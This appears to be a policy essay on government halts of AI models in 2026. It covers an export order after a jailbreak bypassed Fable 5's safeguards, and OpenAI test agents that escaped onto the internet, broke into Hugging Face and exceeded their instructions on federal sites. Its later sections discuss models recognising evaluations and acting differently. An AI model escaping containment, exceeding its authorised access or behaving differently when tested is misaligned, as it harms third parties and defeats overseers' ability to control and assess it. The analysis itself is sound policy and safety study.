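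A more basic question is whether typing a request into a model and reading the answer counts as receiving an export at all. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access to it is not enough. A Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely on someone else's computers was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

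The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies sell software. A skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the rules do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

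Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for building a cyber weapon. This avoids the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. However, Lutnick put his controls on the models rather than on dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the department would have had to show that the safeguards let too many dangerous answers through, which the two sides disputed.

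A control on the weights alone would have been much easier to defend, because the weights are clearly technology. But they stay on servers that Anthropic controls, so such an order would have restricted the company's foreign employees but not its customers. Lutnick's reported remark to Amodei is awkward for the government too. His order did not forbid Americans to use the models, so if he meant to take the models away from them as well, he was using an export power to halt a product at home.

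Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5, and on 23 June it sued in a federal court in Washington to have the order set aside. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the *Export Control Reform Act* and other statutes. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers. In 2010, the companies that challenged the drilling moratorium got a ruling 25 days after it began. The AI suspension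 ended after 18 days, so the government can use the same legal theory again without a court having examined it.

### Supporters, opponents and the Pentagon

The most organised opposition came from computer security professionals. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. Within days, SC Media counted 126 signatures, including at least 26 from current and former heads of security. The signatories thought Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". In their view, the bypass had only allowed Fable to review code for security problems. They expected Chinese models with downloadable weights to catch up within months.

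Not everyone in the field agreed. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic restricted it to Glasswing members. His point about Mythos is fair, but the order also removed Fable, which any defender could use.

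Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself, because it had spent two months explaining that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop Britons from using an American model. He also guessed that people who see AI as a danger to humanity, perhaps including some Anthropic employees, might welcome anything that slowed its development.

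Objections in Congress were mainly about procedure. The four House members, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked what evidence he had, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. At Kessler's hearing in July, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to have its own AI.

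Many people suspected the order was revenge for Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, encouraged this suspicion two days after the order, when he celebrated having "kicked Anthropic out of our building" three months earlier (Fortune, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by stating publicly what threat it had in mind and what steps would remove it.

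Some evidence suggests that the suspension was not simply revenge. Bessent, the first senior official to take up Amazon's warning, had previously helped bring Anthropic back into talks with the White House, and the NSA was worried about foreign access to Mythos rather than the Pentagon contract. The quarrel may still have made officials more willing to believe the worst of Anthropic and less patient with its arguments.

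### The terms of return

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington within two days. Press accounts suggested that officials first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible, and by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model, since they could check a list of organisations but not the general public.

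Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and it blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model answers instead. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which hinders defenders.

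A success rate of 99% is less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Anthropic says the few responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to study bypasses, and someone who tried the same technique 100 times would be fairly conspicuous. So the classifier is probably adequate for this technique, but it offers much less assurance about techniques nobody has reported yet.

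Lutnick attached conditions to the models' return. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power to help them. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

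It is still unclear what counted as a repair, because Fable had no equivalent of an aircraft's certification basis. Anthropic had to satisfy the heads of several agencies, who gave their approval gradually, and nobody has published the standard they applied. The agency heads seem to have first asked for the impossible, then settled for a good defence against one technique. That was a sensible compromise, but another company would struggle to tell from it how much to fix.

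### Why a test result was enough

Fable 5 had harmed no one, and friendly researchers had found the bypass and reported it. Yet a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people became unavailable within about a day. The case is further evidence against the claim that governments halt a technology only after visible damage.

Officials already believed that Mythos was dangerous, largely because Anthropic had told them so, and a test result indicating that its safeguards had failed was therefore enough to persuade them. Nuclear regulators have similarly acted when a company lost its proof of safety, but the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow bypasses and that it was relying on several layers of defence, and one narrow bypass was consistent with that claim. Officials evidently expected more from the safeguards,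 but no rule specified how much more.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two policies that the government might have been following: restricting models only for their added risk, or restricting any model with a sensitive ability, regardless of what other models are on sale. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was a good defence under the first policy but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks the danger of irreversible harm makes the second policy more defensible than its critics admit. He also expects agencies to gradually adopt it, because it does not require them to know what every other model can do.

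An official's comment to Axios on 13 June points to the second policy. The official said that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This was in effect a capability threshold, but the public learned of it from an anonymous remark the day after the government had enforced it. CAISI was already testing frontier models under agreements with the major developers. But as Hoefer points out, the government had no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

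The legal route mattered at least as much as the evidence. Lutnick acted on the president's direction under a power that requires no hearing, vote or public explanation. The order therefore did not need broad political support, and there is little sign that it had it. A halt lasting years, as fleet groundings sometimes do, would have needed more support. By late June the department faced a lawsuit, questions from both parties and complaints from allies, and it is impossible to say how long the order would have held if Anthropic had refused to negotiate.

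### The request to OpenAI

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6, the next model at the Mythos level, only to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and did not mention a jailbreak. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies.

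The officials were stricter than OpenAI's own safety policy. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version of the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step but objected to making it permanent, because that would keep the best tools from defenders, among others.

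This episode makes it less likely that the June order was only meant to punish Anthropic, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the president. But OpenAI received a request about a product it had not yet launched, while Anthropic received an order, backed by criminal penalties, about one that people were already using. The treatment differed partly because OpenAI agreed when officials asked, whereas Anthropic, by the government's account, had refused.

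After tests by CAISI, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described the release as approved by the government, but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and said that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. At the House hearing that month, Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward if the system was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not come forward.

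## The political response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Three weeks after Fable 5 came back online, OpenAI announced that its AI had attacked another company. During a test in July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It damaged the company's computer systems but did not harm anyone's health.

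The break-in was an observable failure. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it before OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own, and OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The public did not have to rely on a developer's analysis, and nobody mistook the attack for an ordinary software fault. Yet no federal agency appears to have ordered OpenAI to stop training, testing or selling a model in the months that followed. If halts follow visible failures, the break-in should have been more likely to trigger one than the jailbreak that stopped Fable in June.

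### What Congress proposed

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off those systems. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

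A company without a working switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. A company that defied an order for 18 days, the length of the June suspension, could owe up to $360 million. A company that sells access to a model would be covered only if it had earned at least $500 million from that model in the previous year, so a seller just above that threshold could owe most of a year's revenue from the model for those 18 days.

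The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill applies to systems a company offers to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, and that one of OpenAI's GPT models was also involved, as Roll Call reported. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide some of these questions when it wrote the detailed rules.

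A sensible reason to exclude tests is that a company might test less if it had to report to a department with shutdown powers every time its testers succeeded in making a model misbehave. But a finding like Amazon's jailbreak would probably not count as an incident either, so the bill would do little about latent hazards. The bill could more easily exclude misbehaviour that stays inside a test and include anything that gets out.

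An order from Homeland Security under the bill would also have come too late to stop this attack, and could have stopped only a later one. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the break-in was over in less than three days.

In the Senate, the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a broader power with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan reported in mid-September that their bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable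 steps. The Senate proposal would have been much closer to licensing than the House bill, because the government could have acted before an incident and the developer would have had to produce evidence.

The Senate talks soon ran short of time before the November midterms. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session before the August recess, preferring to concentrate on child safety. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for acting before the midterms was "essentially shut". On 29 September they reported that the negotiations had stalled, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). On 1 October, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that a Republican objection had blocked a separate bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. House committees had approved 11 AI bills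 over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Senator Bernie Sanders made the most far-reaching proposal. His bill, unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would address an entirely latent hazard, because no one had yet built the technology. In mid-September, neither the Sanders proposal nor separate bills from the Republicans John Kennedy and Josh Hawley had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

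| Proposal | Power it would create | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran bill | Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| FRONTIER Act | The government could halt the deployment of dangerous models | A sponsor outlined changes on 19 November, without a new text |
| Senate talks | The government could block a release, subject to a court challenge | Stalled by 29 September |
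| Sanders bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Unveiled on 23 September |

None of these proposals had become law by the end of November. A dispute over state laws is partly responsible for delaying the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. Lieu has also said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

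Lieu's own bill has better prospects than in the summer. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, and the party takes control of the House in January. Lieu wants the bill passed in the last weeks of the current Congress; otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Congress already had a drug bill before it when the elixir deaths occurred in 1937, but it did not pass one until the following year. Four months without an AI law is therefore weak evidence that the break-in will never produce one.

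In late September, President Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, and the two agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. Although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters after the meeting that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). He later sounded more open to guardrails, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

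### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI halted some of its work without being ordered to. Immediately after the break-in, it suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then restarted them case by case under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

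By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On the night of 6 August, it concluded from internal evaluations that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is a capability threshold in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
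- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that Astra took no part in the break-in. The company therefore faced an observable failure by one model and a latent hazard in another. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and many of those jobs were still paused on 18 August.

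In its August statement, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the break-in, its finding about Astra and rapid progress in its research. The dates help to separate the effects of the first two. The two-week pause in training had ended by 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Condon puts the start in July. The break-in therefore probably prompted the pause, although early test results could have contributed if the pause began in August. The Astra finding accounts for the additional restrictions on Astra.

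Together, the two events probably changed more than either would have alone. OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools, which added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run those models. It also started to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). None of this delayed GPT-6.2 Astra for long. OpenAI released it in mid-November, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models.

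OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions that summer while searching federal websites. At the Department of Education, the agents found developers' access keys, though they collected only public data. In another case, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The timing made it easy to assume, mistakenly, that these incidents caused the pause.

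However, OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), states that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and attributes it to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. The pause began five days before the disclosure, in response to a near miss that only OpenAI could see. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

A developer can halt its own work over a latent hazard without a statute, a judge or popular support, but it also decides when to start again. In September OpenAI promised to resume only when it was "confident" in additional safeguards, and no outsider had the right to check them or object. The EPA did not settle for a similar promise from the maker of DCPA, but no agency had the power to reject OpenAI's.

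### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials had no such agency either, but they could go to court. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco, nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

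The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint, it refused to give details of all the incidents. The complaint also describes other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information.

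OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be true, but it is a poor defence. Shell failed with a similar argument when it complained that heptachlor was still on sale.

Bonta relies mainly on public nuisance, an old doctrine that governments have used against polluted water and unsafe buildings. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance can be anything that injures health or interferes with the use of property, and it is public if it affects a considerable number of people at once. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. Only a few organisations had suffered a break-in, so Bonta needs the risk to everyone else to count. He therefore argues in the complaint that almost any product that depends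 on a computer or an internet connection could be in danger the next time OpenAI loses control of its agents. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

Nuisance law gives this argument some support, because an abatement order is meant to remove a hazard before it does more harm. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld most of an order that made companies pay to remove lead paint from older houses, whether or not a child living there had been poisoned. But in that case, doctors had known for decades what lead does to children, and the paint was still on the walls. OpenAI can argue that it has already removed the hazard by improving its safeguards since July. California will have to show that the danger continues, which is presumably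 why the complaint emphasizes the later incidents and the count of 80.

The suit also makes a simpler claim under California's law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. To win on this claim, the state has to prove that the assurances were misleading, not that a catastrophe is likely. South Korean regulators had a similar advantage when they discovered forged certificates for reactor cables.

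The complaint asks for abatement, an injunction and civil penalties. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, explains that Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. A private plaintiff in Hawaii, suing on a similar theory, has gone further and asked for a pause until the company adopts adequate safety measures, as described in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. If California wins, the judge could in principle stop some of OpenAI's tests until the company meets set conditions. But judges in nuisance cases can also choose a gradual remedy, as they did for Reserve Mining. Closer supervision of testing is more likely than a halt.

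Such a suit is also slow, and Congress might cut it short. The draft bill Anthropic circulated in October would have prevented state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

### The cryptography request

The federal government's next known attempt to stop AI work was unrelated to the break-in. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the codes that protect private data. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they maintain pose no immediate threat to the public.

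The companies did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. A latent hazard had led a federal agency to request a halt, but because no order backed the request, the agency got only part of what it wanted.

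### Public opinion

It is unclear whether the break-in increased public support for a halt. Roll Call, Condon and Boone quote politicians, companies and campaigners but cite no polls. Measuring a change would require polls that asked similar groups of people the same question before and after July 2026. Polls with different wording would not be comparable, because people may well favour "safety rules" but oppose a "pause", and may answer differently if a question mentions China. Without comparable polls, nobody can tell whether Congress failed to act on public alarm or the public was not very alarmed.

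### Too little harm, or no suitable power

The simplest explanation for why no halt followed is that the break-in did too little harm. It had no dead or injured victims whose photographs an official could circulate, as the Secretary of Agriculture did in 1937. Politicians did respond to AI harms that had such victims. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over claims that its chatbot hurt children and gave adults dangerous advice, and Cruz had put child safety ahead of other AI legislation. On this explanation, accidents still lead to regulation, but this one was too small. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most severe event the company had seen, but the public has seen worse in aircraft crashes.

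The amount of visible harm does not easily explain the June suspension, because officials stopped Fable 5 when it had harmed nobody. If visible harm decided the matter, the government should have been more willing to act in July than in June. Greater harm does not guarantee a halt either, since the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash.

Another explanation is that visibility matters less than who already has the legal power to act. In June the Commerce Department had such a power under export-control law. After the break-in, Homeland Security had no power to shut down a model, so Lieu and Moran had to propose one, and California had to adapt a doctrine that judges developed long before computers.

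The Commerce Department still had its export powers in July, but they were poorly suited to this danger. An export order can keep foreigners away from a model, whereas the danger at OpenAI came from an American company testing models it had not yet sold. The department could have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from working on those models, but that would have disrupted the research without making the test environment more secure. No federal power clearly covered internal testing, the activity that caused the danger.

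Law alone does not explain officials' choices, because officials must also want to use the powers they have. They could have publicly asked OpenAI to stop its riskiest tests, as they had asked it in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Perhaps they saw no need, because OpenAI was cooperating and had already paused some of its training. The NRC dropped its order against Davis-Besse for much the same reason, after the plant's owner offered its own measures.

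Officials' priorities may matter as well. The order against Anthropic, the request about GPT-5.6 and the request about cryptography all concerned abilities that foreign governments or criminals could use against the United States. The break-in raised the concern that a company could lose control of its own AI, a concern Trump thought was exaggerated. An administration that sees AI mainly as a contest with China has obvious reasons to keep a powerful model out of foreign hands and to avoid slowing down the company building it.

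On the evidence so far, the lack of a suitable legal power explains the government's response better than the lack of harm does, because it accounts for both June and July. But two events a month apart are weak evidence, especially when the companies' relations with the government were so different. A more damaging incident would be a better test. If harm matters more, a break-in that closed hospitals should bring a federal halt quickly, even under a law that fits poorly. If legal power matters more, officials would spend the first weeks looking for a statute that covered the incident, while the developer decided what to switch off.

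## What an accident proves that an evaluation does not

A plane crash usually proves that the hazard is real, gives investigators a cause to trace, allows a rough guess at the frequency, and leaves victims whom the public can't ignore. The break-in at Hugging Face proved that AI agents could get out of a test and attack another company, and it drew attention, but it injured nobody and gave little idea of how soon to expect another. An official who wants to halt an AI model because of an evaluation has to find other ways to prove that the hazard is real, trace its cause, estimate its frequency, and get the public's attention.

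### Whether the danger is real

A crash proves that an aircraft can crash, but after an evaluation people can still argue about whether the model would do the same thing outside the test, or whether a model that passed would go on behaving well. These doubts have grown because models increasingly recognise tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release as a result.

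*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models were asked to classify 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

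Recognising a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted, and a model that can do either won't necessarily behave differently. The evidence that models change their behaviour is weaker than the evidence that they can recognise tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six downloadable models and found that the internal activity of all six distinguished tests from real conversations. But when they asked each model 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times, at least 93.9% of its answers contained no sign that it suspected a test. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model.

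These were fairly small models, and frontier models may be worse in this respect. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. A test can exaggerate a danger as well as hide it, because models don't always behave better when they detect the test. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, some comply more readily with harmful requests if nothing real seems to be at stake.

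Both problems appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the successors to the suspended models. In one test, an early version of Mythos 5.1 talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it. It handled the user well, but its internal activity suggested that it was treating the conversation as a graded exercise. In other tests, it took an unauthorised action while seeming to believe that its surroundings were fake. Both results are therefore weak evidence of how safe or dangerous the model is.

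A model told that it is in a simulation can still do real damage. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had reported three incidents in July in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic explained elsewhere that the instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the test environment to the open internet.

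In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because a few recent incidents had made it less certain. It believed that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The company had far more test results than any regulator is likely to see, but those results had not led it to raise the estimate.

### Tracing the cause

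Finding the cause of an accident takes time. Investigators of the Lion Air crash took a year to finish their report, and the MD-11s were grounded before anyone knew why the engine had come off. Evaluations have an advantage here because testers can repeat them, whereas investigators cannot repeat a crash. Testers can give a model the same task a thousand times, change one instruction or remove one safeguard, and see what changes the result. After a repair, they can run the test again.

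Test results are hard to dismiss, especially when they show what a model can do. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network can break into such a network, whether or not it identified the exercise as a test. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the ability or the testers may have prompted it badly.

But repeating a test also repeats its flaws. Li and colleagues collected records of real use from several models. The model that produced a record should not have affected how test-like the record seemed, yet in a separate experiment it accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores. Using the same questions for every model could also understate a model's ability to spot tests by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models in the study. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities,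 notes that tests of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple features of the design. It calls for precise, repeatable measurement, partly because less uncertainty would allow smaller safety margins.

Outsiders also need the developer's help to repeat a test properly, because only the developer can supply a version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when independent testers gave Fable 5 an exam of long tasks, it refused about 35% of them. An older model took over partway through these tasks, and the system recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer. A tester who overlooked the log would have graded two models as one. Another testing firm reported that Fable refused nearly all its questions on biology and cybersecurity, the subjects where a regulator would most want to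 know what the model can do.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests during 10 business days of access. After the July incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with wide access to transcripts and to employees who could share confidential information. The assessment and the investigation were different jobs, but it is telling that outsiders got a much closer look after something had gone wrong. In June no outsider could settle the dispute over Amazon's finding by repeating the test, because the models were offline.

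### From a score to a frequency

One crash gives a crude accident rate, because airlines know how many flights their aircraft have made. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA could forecast 15 more crashes because it also had figures for the fleet's size and working life, though it had to guess how many pilots would cope with the same failure. An evaluation score comes with no such figures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls capability scores proxies for hazard, because they leave out who will use the model, what they will use it for and what defences they will meet.

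*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sets out what is missing in a formula:

Expected harm = failure rate in the test × how often the situation arises × severity

Suppose half the jailbreaks in a test work on a model. In a collection of about a million real conversations, well-known jailbreak patterns appeared in 9,845, or just under 1%. If those attempts succeeded as often as the ones in the test, the model would fail in about one conversation in 200. Most of those users would probably get nothing worse than a rude story. The risk of a biological weapon also depends on how many people would seriously try to make one, which no sample of ordinary conversations can reveal.

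Researchers have tried to turn evaluation scores into probabilities using expert judgment. *The Role of Risk Modeling* describes a 2025 study by Murray in which cybersecurity experts looked at increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve, then estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of a cyberattack. The resulting probabilities are still opinions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests reviewing the risk model if the estimates imply a tenfold rise in damage but actual yearly losses do not change. This is a sensible check for common crimes, but it cannot be applied to a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no yearly losses to compare with the estimates.

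Carpenter and colleagues point out that even drug regulators' record of side effects depends on standard terms, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that took more than a century to develop.

Without such a record, a company can easily set a bad score aside, whereas an airline could not call a crash inconclusive. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run a campaign to manipulate people, a version without its usual refusals scored in the range Anthropic associates with its higher level of danger. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to show differences between models and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons, but they were also good reasons to doubt the test before anyone ran it.

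### How much a bad result should count

Even a fairly accurate test can be wrong most of the time that it raises an alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 model in 20 is truly dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 2,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are not. The test flags 90 of the dangerous models and 190 of the safe ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is

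90 / (90 + 190) ≈ 32%

Now give the 280 flagged models a second test that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. It flags 81 of the 90 dangerous models but only 19 of the 190 safe ones:

81 / (81 + 19) = 81%

The improvement depends on the second test making different mistakes. Suppose half of the 190 false alarms came from a scoring rule that counts certain harmless answers as harmful, and both tests use this rule. The second test would repeat those 95 mistakes and, by chance, about five of the others. Both tests would then flag 100 safe models and 81 dangerous ones, so a model flagged twice would be dangerous only about 45% of the time. If the second test repeated every result of the first, the figure would stay at 32%, however many times anyone ran it. Two laboratories that use the same questions, the same grading model and the same developer-supplied version of the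 AI model therefore provide much less evidence than two that work separately.

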